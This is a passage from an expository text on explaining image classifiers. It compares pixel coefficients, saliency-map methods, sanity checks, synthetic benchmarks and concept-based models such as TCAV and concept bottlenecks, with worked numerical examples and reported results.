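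Researchers often use pixel flipping to check whether an explanation is faithful. Removing pixel 2 from the formula raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing the average. Any explanation that marks pixel 2 as important would therefore pass this check.

### True to the model or true to the data?

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues turn the idea behind these tests into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives an input non-zero importance only when the input is statistically associated with the target. They consider it necessary, though not sufficient, for most uses of explanations. Without it, a radiologist may reject a classifier for relying on healthy tissue that it uses only to correct for the brightness of the scan, or a scientist may announce a link between a disease and an unrelated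 measurement. They apply the same criticism to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, and say that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate, but some of them may still be suppressors.

The reply is that the classifier does use pixel 2. Its coefficient is −1, the predictions become much less accurate without it, and an explanation that gives it zero would misdescribe the model. The last row of the λ table strengthens this reply, because the activation pattern there gives a substantial score to a pixel that the model ignores. Wilming and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Janzing and co-authors that tends to support this view. It recommends that SHAP average over the other inputs, ignoring their correlation with the input being scored. For a linear model, this makes an input's score its coefficient times its difference from its average. That score is faithful to the model's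 formula and is non-zero for the suppressor.

The disagreement is partly about what "using a pixel" means. Turning up the lamp raises both pixels by the same amount, and the output does not change because the model's response to pixel 2 cancels its response to pixel 1. But if a strip of black tape on the belt lowers only pixel 2, by 3, the output rises by 3, and a dark tile scores 2 instead of −1 and is classified as pale. Wilming and colleagues accept that a pixel's influence on the model is useful for debugging, but object that correlated pixels can't normally change independently. The lamp does change both pixels together, but the tape changes only one.

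So the two sides answer different questions. The coefficient describes how a pixel relates to the class given the other pixels, while the association describes how it relates to the class on its own. An engineer who maintains the camera needs the coefficient, because it shows that dirt on the belt can cause errors. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs also needs it, because deleting pixel 2 for its lack of association would ruin the classifier. A scientist who wants to know where the classes differ needs the association, because the coefficient of −1 would wrongly suggest that they differ at pixel 2.

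Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the pixels that are both associated with the class and marked by a conventional method. For the tiles, this would leave pixel 1, which suits the scientist but hides the pixel that the engineer has to keep clean. Reporting both the coefficient and the association for each pixel loses less information. A coefficient of −1 with an association of 0 is the pattern expected of a suppressor, though someone would still have to find out which noise it cancels.

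The association property also excludes pixels that are informative only in combination, which matters for photographs. Suppose the class depends on whether two pixels have the same colour, and each is black or white equally often in both classes. Neither pixel alone is associated with the class, so the property would require both to score zero, even though together they determine the class. A deep network can use such a relationship, though a linear classifier can't. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in photographs the information may lie in the dependencies between pixels, and leave a suitable definition to future work.

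Some users need information that neither number provides. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on applicants' sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or as a suppressor, for example to correct a test on which men and women with the same ability get different scores. Removing sex from the model would end a discriminatory practice in the first case and could introduce one in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator has to know how the test scores came about. Haufe and colleagues therefore want developers to establish and formally define what each user needs to know before they design a method.

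## Do saliency maps explain more than pixel coefficients?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of one picture by its importance to one prediction. For a linear classifier, the simplest saliency map is the weight image, so it adds nothing to the coefficients. A deep network has no weight image, and a pixel can count for a class in one picture and against it in another. A separate saliency map for each picture can show this change, which a fixed coefficient can't. How reliable the map is depends on the method used to produce it.

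### A slope for every pixel

The gradient of a logit gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value rises slightly and the other pixels stay fixed. In a linear classifier this rate is the pixel's coefficient, whatever the picture contains, so the gradient map for the digit 7 is the same for a clear 7, a smudged 7 and an empty frame. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added. For a linear model these maps are identical, so SmoothGrad also returns the coefficients, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

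Deep networks differ because of their non-linear functions. A very common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a tiny network with two pixels and the logit

> z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The function |x₁ − x₂| gives the size of the difference between two pixels. If their values are 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. If the values are 0.2 and 0.8, the signs are reversed. A linear classifier can't represent this function because it has to use the same coefficient for pixel 1 in both pictures, but the gradient map shows the correct signs for both.

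The slopes hold only for small changes, though, whereas a linear coefficient holds for a change of any size. In the second picture, as pixel 1 rises from 0.2 to 1, the logit falls from 0.6 to 0 and then rises to 0.2. A constant slope of −1 would take it to −0.2.

A slope can also be zero at a pixel that matters a great deal. Suppose the logit depends on one pixel in this way:

> z = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

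Suppose a classifier's logit rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's value x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At x = 0.8 the slope is zero, so the gradient map leaves the pixel blank, although setting the pixel to 0 would lower the logit to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

### Adding up the slopes from a baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the picture with a baseline, usually one in which every value is zero. It moves from the baseline to the picture in a straight line, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and computes

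> score = (pixel value − baseline value) × average slope

In the example, the slope is 2 for the first five eighths of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1.25, so the score is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is how much the logit rose. The scores of all pixels always add up to the difference between the picture's logit and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

In a linear model the slope never changes, so a pixel's score is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this amount for the linear case. That must be a mistake, because the scores would then add up to only half the change in the logit.) The map varies from picture to picture even for a linear classifier, because it shows how much each pixel contributes to the change in the logit for that picture.

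The choice of baseline can hide evidence. Suppose the centre pixel has a coefficient of −0.5 for the digit 0. In a picture of a 0, the centre is empty. If the baseline is a blank image, the pixel equals its baseline value and scores zero, although the hole helps distinguish a 0 from an 8. If the baseline is the average training image, the hole gets a positive score. Mensch standardises the pixels in his MNIST model, so a baseline of zero means the average image. The same baseline setting therefore gives a different map depending on the data preparation.

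Completeness also doesn't determine how a small change to a pixel would affect the logit. Suppose two models both have a logit of 0 when a pixel is 0 and a logit of 1 when it is 1. In the first model, the logit rises steadily. In the second, it climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 in both models, but when the pixel is at 1, darkening it slightly lowers the logit in the first model and raises it in the second.

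*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and co-authors, generalises this problem. It assumes that the method is complete and linear (its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each), as integrated gradients and SHAP are. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the picture, as neural networks can. Under these assumptions, the scores may do no better than random guessing at telling whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. The theorem is about what can happen across such a class, so the scores may still be informative for a particular trained network. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which measures the slope directly. Anyone with access to the model can also change the pixel and run the model again.

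### From pixels to regions

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the logit's average slope over all its positions, adds up the weighted maps, and turns negative totals into zero. If one filter responds with 4 in the upper left and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds with 3 in the lower right and has a weight of −0.2, the result is 2 in the upper left and 0 in the lower right, where the −0.6 that counted against the class is lost. The map is also coarse. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

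LIME works with superpixels and needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the picture and, in each one, replaces a random selection of superpixels with a reference value such as grey. It runs the network on every copy and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels were kept. Copies with fewer replaced superpixels count for more in the fit. A lasso penalty would make the linear model sparse, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a ridge penalty as the default for images.

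Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when an ear and a patch of grass are both visible, 0.6 with only the ear, 0.5 with only the grass and 0.2 with neither. Ignoring the penalty, LIME's coefficients are 0.4 for the ear and 0.3 for the grass, and they reproduce all four probabilities. If the probability were instead 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise, LIME would give each a coefficient of 0.35 when all four versions of the image are weighted equally. LIME's linear model can't describe this combination, because removing either the ear or the grass from the full image lowers the probability by 0.7, and then removing the other has no effect.

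When LIME is applied without a penalty to the logit of a linear classifier, each superpixel's score equals the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's coefficient times its difference from the reference value. The integrated gradients scores for those pixels add up to the same number if both methods use the same baseline.

| Method | Result for a linear logit | What it adds for a deep network |
|---|---|---|
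| Gradient | The weight image | Slopes that fit this picture, for small changes |
| Integrated gradients | Coefficient × difference from the baseline | Scores that add up to the change in the logit |
| Grad-CAM | Not defined | Places where learned features support the class |
| LIME | The products above, added up over each superpixel | The approximate effect of removing whole regions |

### Would a network that learned nothing give the same map?

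People often judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the object. Adebayo and colleagues used two tests to show that this is unreliable. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same after the change can't help anyone debug the trained network.

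Randomizing the network's layers changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, no matter how many layers were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's.

In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers changed. A viewer who looked only at the outline would have thought the map was still correct.

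A saliency map can show the shape of a digit even when the model can't recognise digits. In a linear model of MNIST with random coefficients, the gradient map is noise. Integrated gradients multiplies each coefficient by the pixel's value, so empty pixels score zero and inked pixels get random scores, which makes the digit's shape visible in the map.

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels.

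Some saliency maps look plausible because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues derived this resemblance for a network with one 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLU and a sum. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so all the slopes are equal. At an edge, the set of active units changes, so the slope does too, even if the filter is random.

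These tests are easy to pass. A lasso's weight image passes the first one by definition, because it consists of the model's parameters. The coefficient of −1 that the tile classifier gives to the bare belt passes for the same reason. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network with built-in maps, which changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized. The paper infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights.

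*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data, so a failure also needs careful interpretation. The test pictures contained two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A picture with only one object makes a poorer test, because a map that just outlines the object will look right for almost any network.

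### Confident predictions from a few scattered pixels

A saliency map can accurately show which pixels a network relies on and still mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a network to make a confident prediction. Their procedure starts with the full picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence the least. For CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, under 5% of the pixels, or about 51 at most, were enough on average for 99% confidence.

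They also kept exactly 5% of each picture and compared the pixels that the procedure selected with pixels chosen at random. These are the results for ResNet18, one of their three types of network:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

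Four people tried to classify 100 of the pictures while seeing only the selected 5% of their pixels, and were right 19.2% of the time on average. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people recognise about 94% of the full pictures. Carter and colleagues suspect that people did slightly better than guessing because of colour, since blue suggests an aeroplane or a ship.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels mostly traced the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they lay in the sky. But some of these patterns came from the selection procedure. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the selected pixels gathered along the bottom border only because of how the algorithm broke ties.

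Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, since new networks could learn from them and apply what they learned to new pictures. But the new networks may have learned from the positions of the pixels instead. The procedure chooses pixels that maintain the original network's confidence in its own prediction, which is right about 95% of the time, so the positions may reveal the correct label. Training a network on the positions alone, with every selected pixel painted white, would show how much they reveal.

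A network that can classify a picture from a subset of its pixels may still use the rest when given the full picture. Many different subsets may each be enough, just as a lasso can predict equally well from several sets of correlated pixels. A subset that is enough for one network may also not be enough for another. ResNet18 classified its own subsets correctly 94.8% of the time, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified the same subsets correctly only 25.8% of the time.

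If a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful map has to show them, and a method that favours tidy, object-shaped maps will make the network look better than it is. Carter and colleagues found that dropping a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing is a partial remedy. ResNet18 then needed larger subsets of pixels to classify an image. Its accuracy fell by one percentage point on normal pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones.

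### Pictures with a known answer

XAI-TRIS is a collection of artificial pictures with known important pixels, built around tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe how a program makes them. In most of the tasks,

> picture = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

where α sets how clearly the shape stands out. In the easiest task, a T in the upper left indicates one class and an L in the lower right indicates the other. In a harder task the shapes appear at random positions and rotations. A third task puts both shapes in every picture, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match. The statistical association property would miss such a combination, but the benchmark counts all the pixels of both shapes as important because the program that made the pictures used them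 to encode the class.

The backgrounds are plain noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes a pixel beside the shape share some noise with the pixels inside it, so the outside pixel can act as a suppressor. One score is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the shape. Another measures how far the importance would have to move for all of it to fall there.

Clark and colleagues report that popular explanation methods often do little or no better than random maps on such benchmarks and can do worse than plain edge detectors. They also found that equally accurate networks can get different explanations. Their platform, EXACT, tests new methods. A researcher uploads a method's code, the platform runs it on pictures the researcher has never seen, and a leaderboard compares the result with earlier ones.

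These scores are open to the same dispute as the tests with linear models, because a map loses points for marking a suppressor that the network uses. The edge detectors did well partly because tetrominoes have sharp edges. Gjølbye and colleagues show examples in which the edge detectors fail on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have softer outlines.

### Repairing local maps

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which applies the activation pattern to one picture at a time. It first fits a local linear model around the picture, as LIME does. Then it takes real training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the picture, and computes how each input varies across them with the local model's output rather than the true label.

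Their small example shows the idea. Three pixels have the values

> pixel 1 = s₁ + d, pixel 2 = s₂ − d, pixel 3 = d

and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best score is (pixel 1 − pixel 3) × (pixel 2 + pixel 3), which equals s₁ × s₂. In a picture with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, its gradient is (2, 1, −1), so pixel 3 looks important although it contains only noise. The local linear model is 2 × pixel 1 + pixel 2 − pixel 3, or 2s₁ + s₂ once the d terms cancel. Pixel 3 doesn't vary with that output, and if all three quantities have a variance of 1 the covariances are (2, 1, 0).

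Gjølbye and colleagues go too far in stating that pixel 3 gets zero for any local weighting that depends only on distance. Giving more weight to nearby images also weakens the correlations that the method depends on. If s₁, s₂ and d are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the weights follow a bell curve with the same variance, the covariances are about (0.92, 0.58, −0.17). Pixel 3's score is then less than a fifth of pixel 1's in size, compared with half in the gradient, but it isn't zero. With a much narrower weighting, the scores return to the same proportions as in the gradient.

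On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved around. However, edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings using images with known correct explanations, which someone with ordinary photographs wouldn't have. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with the image being explained, and they warn that natural images may not meet this requirement. Brain scans suit it better because they show the same anatomy in a standard view.

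### Where, but not how

Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of a picture matters but not how the network uses it. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so the second appears to support an absurd answer just as well as the first supports the correct one. Someone who saw only the first might mistake it for an explanation. A map of the difference between the two logits would show which regions favour the dog over the flute, but not what about the fur counts as evidence for a flute.

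The best defence of saliency maps is that sometimes the location they highlight is all one needs to know. Lapuschkin and co-authors used such maps in 2019 to expose a classifier that recognised horse photographs by a copyright tag. Carter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can rely on source tags and other artefacts that people readily understand. When a map highlights a tag in the corner of a picture, people can see that something is wrong without knowing what the network computes from the letters.

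In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 participants to test how much saliency maps help people. Each participant saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then had to predict its answers for seven new pictures. Each participant did this three times. The new pictures came without maps, so participants couldn't read the classifier's answer off a map and had to use what they had learned about the classifier.

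Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second told two plant families apart by their leaves, which laypeople can't easily do. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the experiment used equal numbers of its right and wrong answers. The table shows participants' accuracy relative to that of people who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

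| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × picture | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round of the husky task, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. The classifier relied on the background in that task, and a map can highlight the background. No method helped participants predict the classifier's answers on the foxes. Both fox species have ears and a snout, so a map that highlights an ear doesn't show whether the ear's size, outline or colour determined the answer.

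Colin and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. But most of the contrast comes from comparing three tasks that also differ in other ways, and the fox experiment, with about 30 people per condition, could have been too small to detect a slight benefit. Fel, who took part in this work, likewise concludes in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

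The experiments also cast doubt on pixel flipping, which ranks saliency methods by how much the classifier's score drops when a map's top-rated pixels are removed. The size of the drop didn't predict which maps helped people, and some of the maps that scored best were among the least useful.

### Wavelets instead of pixels

Some of the difficulty comes from describing pictures by their pixels. A wavelet representation describes a picture by averages and differences at several scales. For example, a row of eight pixels might have the value 200 in the first four and 40 in the last four. The row's average is 120, each half lies 80 above or below it, and there are no differences within either half. Two non-zero numbers, 120 and 80, therefore describe the row, while a list of pixels needs eight.

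CartoonX, a method by Kolek and co-authors, searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve the classifier's output when noise replaces the rest. The result looks like a simplified picture with smooth areas and a few edges. Sparsity means something different here than in the lasso, because seven wavelets can cover a wall, a sky and the edge between them, while seven non-zero pixels are only seven dots. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes another wavelet method, which passes the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues on a network trained on ImageNet. Neither sparsity nor passing this test makes a wavelet a nameable part of an animal, and the viewer still has to guess which aspect of the retained shape the network used.

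### Building the map into the network

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that most maps are post-hoc and needn't match how the network reached its prediction. In their networks, called PiNets, the prediction has to pass through the map:

> logit = a + sum of π(x) × pixel value

This is the formula of a linear classifier, except that a deep network computes new coefficients π(x) for every picture x. The map consists of these coefficients. Multiplying them by the pixel values and adding the results gives the logit exactly, so in that sense the map can't be wrong.

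But unlike an ordinary pixel coefficient, π(x) changes with the image, so it can't be used alone to predict the effect of changing a pixel. Suppose an image has one pixel, with coefficient π(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.8 the coefficient is 0.2 and the pixel contributes 0.16 to the logit. The positive coefficient suggests that more ink would raise the logit, but at x = 0.9 the coefficient falls to 0.1 and the contribution to 0.09. The map correctly shows how the final sum works out for this picture, but predicting the effect of a change also requires knowing how the deep network would adjust the coefficients, which is as hard to follow as before.

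An exact map can also be meaningless. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether a picture contained a triangle among squares and circles. The networks were accurate but their maps looked random when the part that produces the map had an unsuitable design. With a better design, the maps marked the triangles, although the networks were trained without the triangles' locations.

The PiNets' maps matched the triangles better than Grad-CAM's when both kept their raw scores. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no masks, using the cut-off that agreed best with the known answers, the standard PiNets did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and needed further training techniques or averaging over ten networks to match it. Showing the networks the correct maps for 25 of the 800 training pictures made the masks almost perfect, but this only works when someone already knows what the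 explanation should look like.

A PiNet was also tested on satellite pictures of floods. Its training labels gave only the number of water pixels in each picture, and it had to predict that number by adding up a map. The map found 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. Both also marked a lot of dry land as water. The overlap between predicted and actual water was only 26% of the area covered by either for the PiNet, and 33% for the other network. Flood mapping suits this approach because the user wants the map itself, to see where the water is.

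## Can a classifier be explained by parts and concepts instead of pixels?

Most of the trouble with pixel coefficients comes from pixels having no meaning of their own. Features that people can name are easier to interpret, but using them can make a classifier less accurate. In a small experiment posted on an internet forum, a programmer compared two decision trees on MNIST, each limited to three yes-or-no tests per image. One tree received five nameable features: the picture's average brightness, the average brightness of the digit's outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. Its tests made sense. It called any digit narrower than 7.5 pixels a 1, and it used the number of corners to tell a 4 from a 7. But it classified only 33% of the training images correctly. The other tree received the 784 raw pixel values and got 50% right, although nobody could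 say why it tested those particular pixels. The tree with named features needed up to ten tests per image to reach about 50%.

Both trees were too small to predict all ten digits, because three tests in a row lead to at most eight end points. One person also chose the five features quickly, and a count of closed loops might have helped a lot. The experiment shows that features people can name don't always predict well, but good nameable features may still exist.

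People can supply better features. MIT CSAIL's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* describes Flock, a system that collects people's reasons for their classifications, such as "It has flowers" for a painting by Monet. The system groups similar reasons, and people write one question for each group, such as whether the painting has flowers or lilies. According to the course, these features gave better results than raw data, machine-generated features or human classification alone. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a language model writes the features as small programs, and decision trees combine them. The paper reports high-quality predictors without a neural network on tasks that include MNIST. However, the features often run to hundreds of functions and tens of thousands of lines of code, so a person could read any one function but could hardly read the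 whole classifier.

For photographs, researchers have mostly kept the deep network and tried to connect it to concepts or parts. They can test a trained network for a concept, train a network to predict concepts before it predicts the class, or train one to compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures.

### Testing a trained network for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network's prediction is to a concept that the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user does the following:

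1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the numbers that one chosen layer produces.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped pictures from the random ones by these numbers. Its coefficients define a direction in the layer, the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra logit rises when the layer's numbers move slightly in that direction.
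5. Count the zebra photographs for which the logit rises.

Step 4 multiplies the logit's gradient by the concept vector, number by number, and adds up the products. In a layer with only two numbers, the concept vector might be (0.6, 0.8). A zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1) then has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and one with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If 160 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 160/200, or 0.8.

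The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. It would still be 0.8 if the 160 positive values were all 0.01 and the 40 negative ones were all −1. In a layer that feeds directly into the logits, the gradient is the class's coefficients, which are the same for every photograph, so a single run can only return 0 or 1.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. This test removed "dotted" in one layer, where it had scored high for zebras. But a concept can pass with a very weak effect. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would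 pass easily.

In two widely used image classifiers, the method found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", which suggests a bias in the training pictures. In a network that grades eye disease caused by diabetes, the concept of aneurysms scored high for the mild grade, although aneurysms indicate a more serious grade. The network often misclassified mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less importance for the mild grade. A saliency map could have marked the aneurysms in one picture, but the doctor would have had to look through many maps to find the pattern.

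Kim and colleagues also ran a test with an approximately known answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong for each network. A network that loses accuracy when the captions are removed must have relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched this check. Fifty people who saw saliency maps of the same networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time; guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison somewhat favours TCAV, because it set TCAV scores against people's readings of saliency maps without testing what people would conclude from the scores.

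### How much depends on the example pictures?

A TCAV score depends on which pictures stand for the concept and which serve as the random set. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes how a user could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same network and concept. It proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Quadrupling N should therefore halve the vector's typical deviation. Experiments on images, text, tables and mixed data agreed with the 1/N result.

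The score itself can stay unstable however large the number N of random pictures is, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. For example, 100 zebra photographs might include 40 with a clearly positive sensitivity, 20 with a clearly negative one, and 40 that share the same gradient and have a sensitivity that approaches zero as N grows. Tiny changes in the vector then make those last 40 sensitivities all positive or all negative, and the score jumps between 0.8 and 0.4. Averaging over runs reduces this variation. If the two values are equally likely, a single run has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the average of 25 runs has one of 0.04.

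Averaging can't correct a bad choice of concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones. If most of the striped pictures show shirts, the vector may partly stand for clothing in all 500 runs. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that vectors for the same concept can point in quite different directions when they come from different collections of pictures. They also cite other work that found that the direction varies with the layer and with where the concept appears in the picture, and that vectors for related concepts overlap.

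A concept vector also consists of the coefficients of a linear classifier, so it can contain suppressors. Suppose one unit in the layer responds to stripes plus some background noise, and a second unit responds only to the noise. The best separator is (1, −1), because the second unit cancels the noise in the first. If the zebra logit is the first unit plus twice the second, its gradient is (1, 2), and the sensitivity is proportional to 1 − 2 = −1. TCAV would give stripes a negative sensitivity in every photograph, as if they counted against a zebra. But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first unit and raises the logit. Wenkmann and Garreau mention a recent remedy by Pahde and co-authors, who use pattern-based vectors that follow how the layer's numbers vary with the concept. The activation pattern is based on the same idea. In the example, this approach gives the direction (1,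 0) and the correct sign.

### Predicting the concepts first

TCAV can only find concepts that a network happens to have learned. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train the network to use concepts that people choose in advance. One part predicts the concepts from the picture, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second part predicts the class from these concept scores alone. The second part can be a linear classifier. A species' logit might then be

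> 3 × (red wing) − 2 × (long beak)

With predicted scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the logit is 2.7 − 1.6 = 1.1. If a birdwatcher sees that the beak is short and changes the 0.8 to 0, the logit rises to 2.7. The formula is the same kind as the pixel model's, but a person can check each input against the picture and correct it.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays labeled with ten medical concepts, such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 attributes, from a collection called CUB. They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent model, the second part learns from the true concepts. In the sequential model, it learns from the first part's predictions. In the joint model, both parts learn together. The table shows the errors on new pictures. The knee error is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3.

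| Model | Knee error | Bird error | Bird error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

Using concepts did not raise the error on the knees but did raise it on the birds. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which each species appeared against one kind of background during training and another during testing. Different species share a concept such as a red wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them. The bottleneck models were less misled by the background, but they still got nearly half of these pictures wrong.

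The bird models got about 3% of the 112 attributes wrong, or roughly four per picture. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers, as TCAV does, to find the same attributes in an ordinary network, the error was about 9%, or ten per picture.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true ones. On the knee data, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, accuracy didn't rise much until they corrected several groups of attributes. These results assume that the person correcting the concepts is never wrong. Corrections made a joint model slightly worse if its training had put too little weight on the concepts. On the knee data, corrections also helped less when the second part of the model was linear than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why.

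They also stress that a correction changes what the model receives, not the knee. Swelling might help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's score for swelling could then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the patient. A coefficient on a named concept therefore needs to be interpreted as carefully as one on a pixel, because the familiar name makes it easy to mistake the coefficient for a medical fact.

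### What else do the concept scores carry?

The main objection is leakage, where concept scores can pass on information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found such leakage, which makes the second part of the model harder to interpret. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates the problem with a model that has to decide from only two concepts whether an MNIST digit is odd or even.

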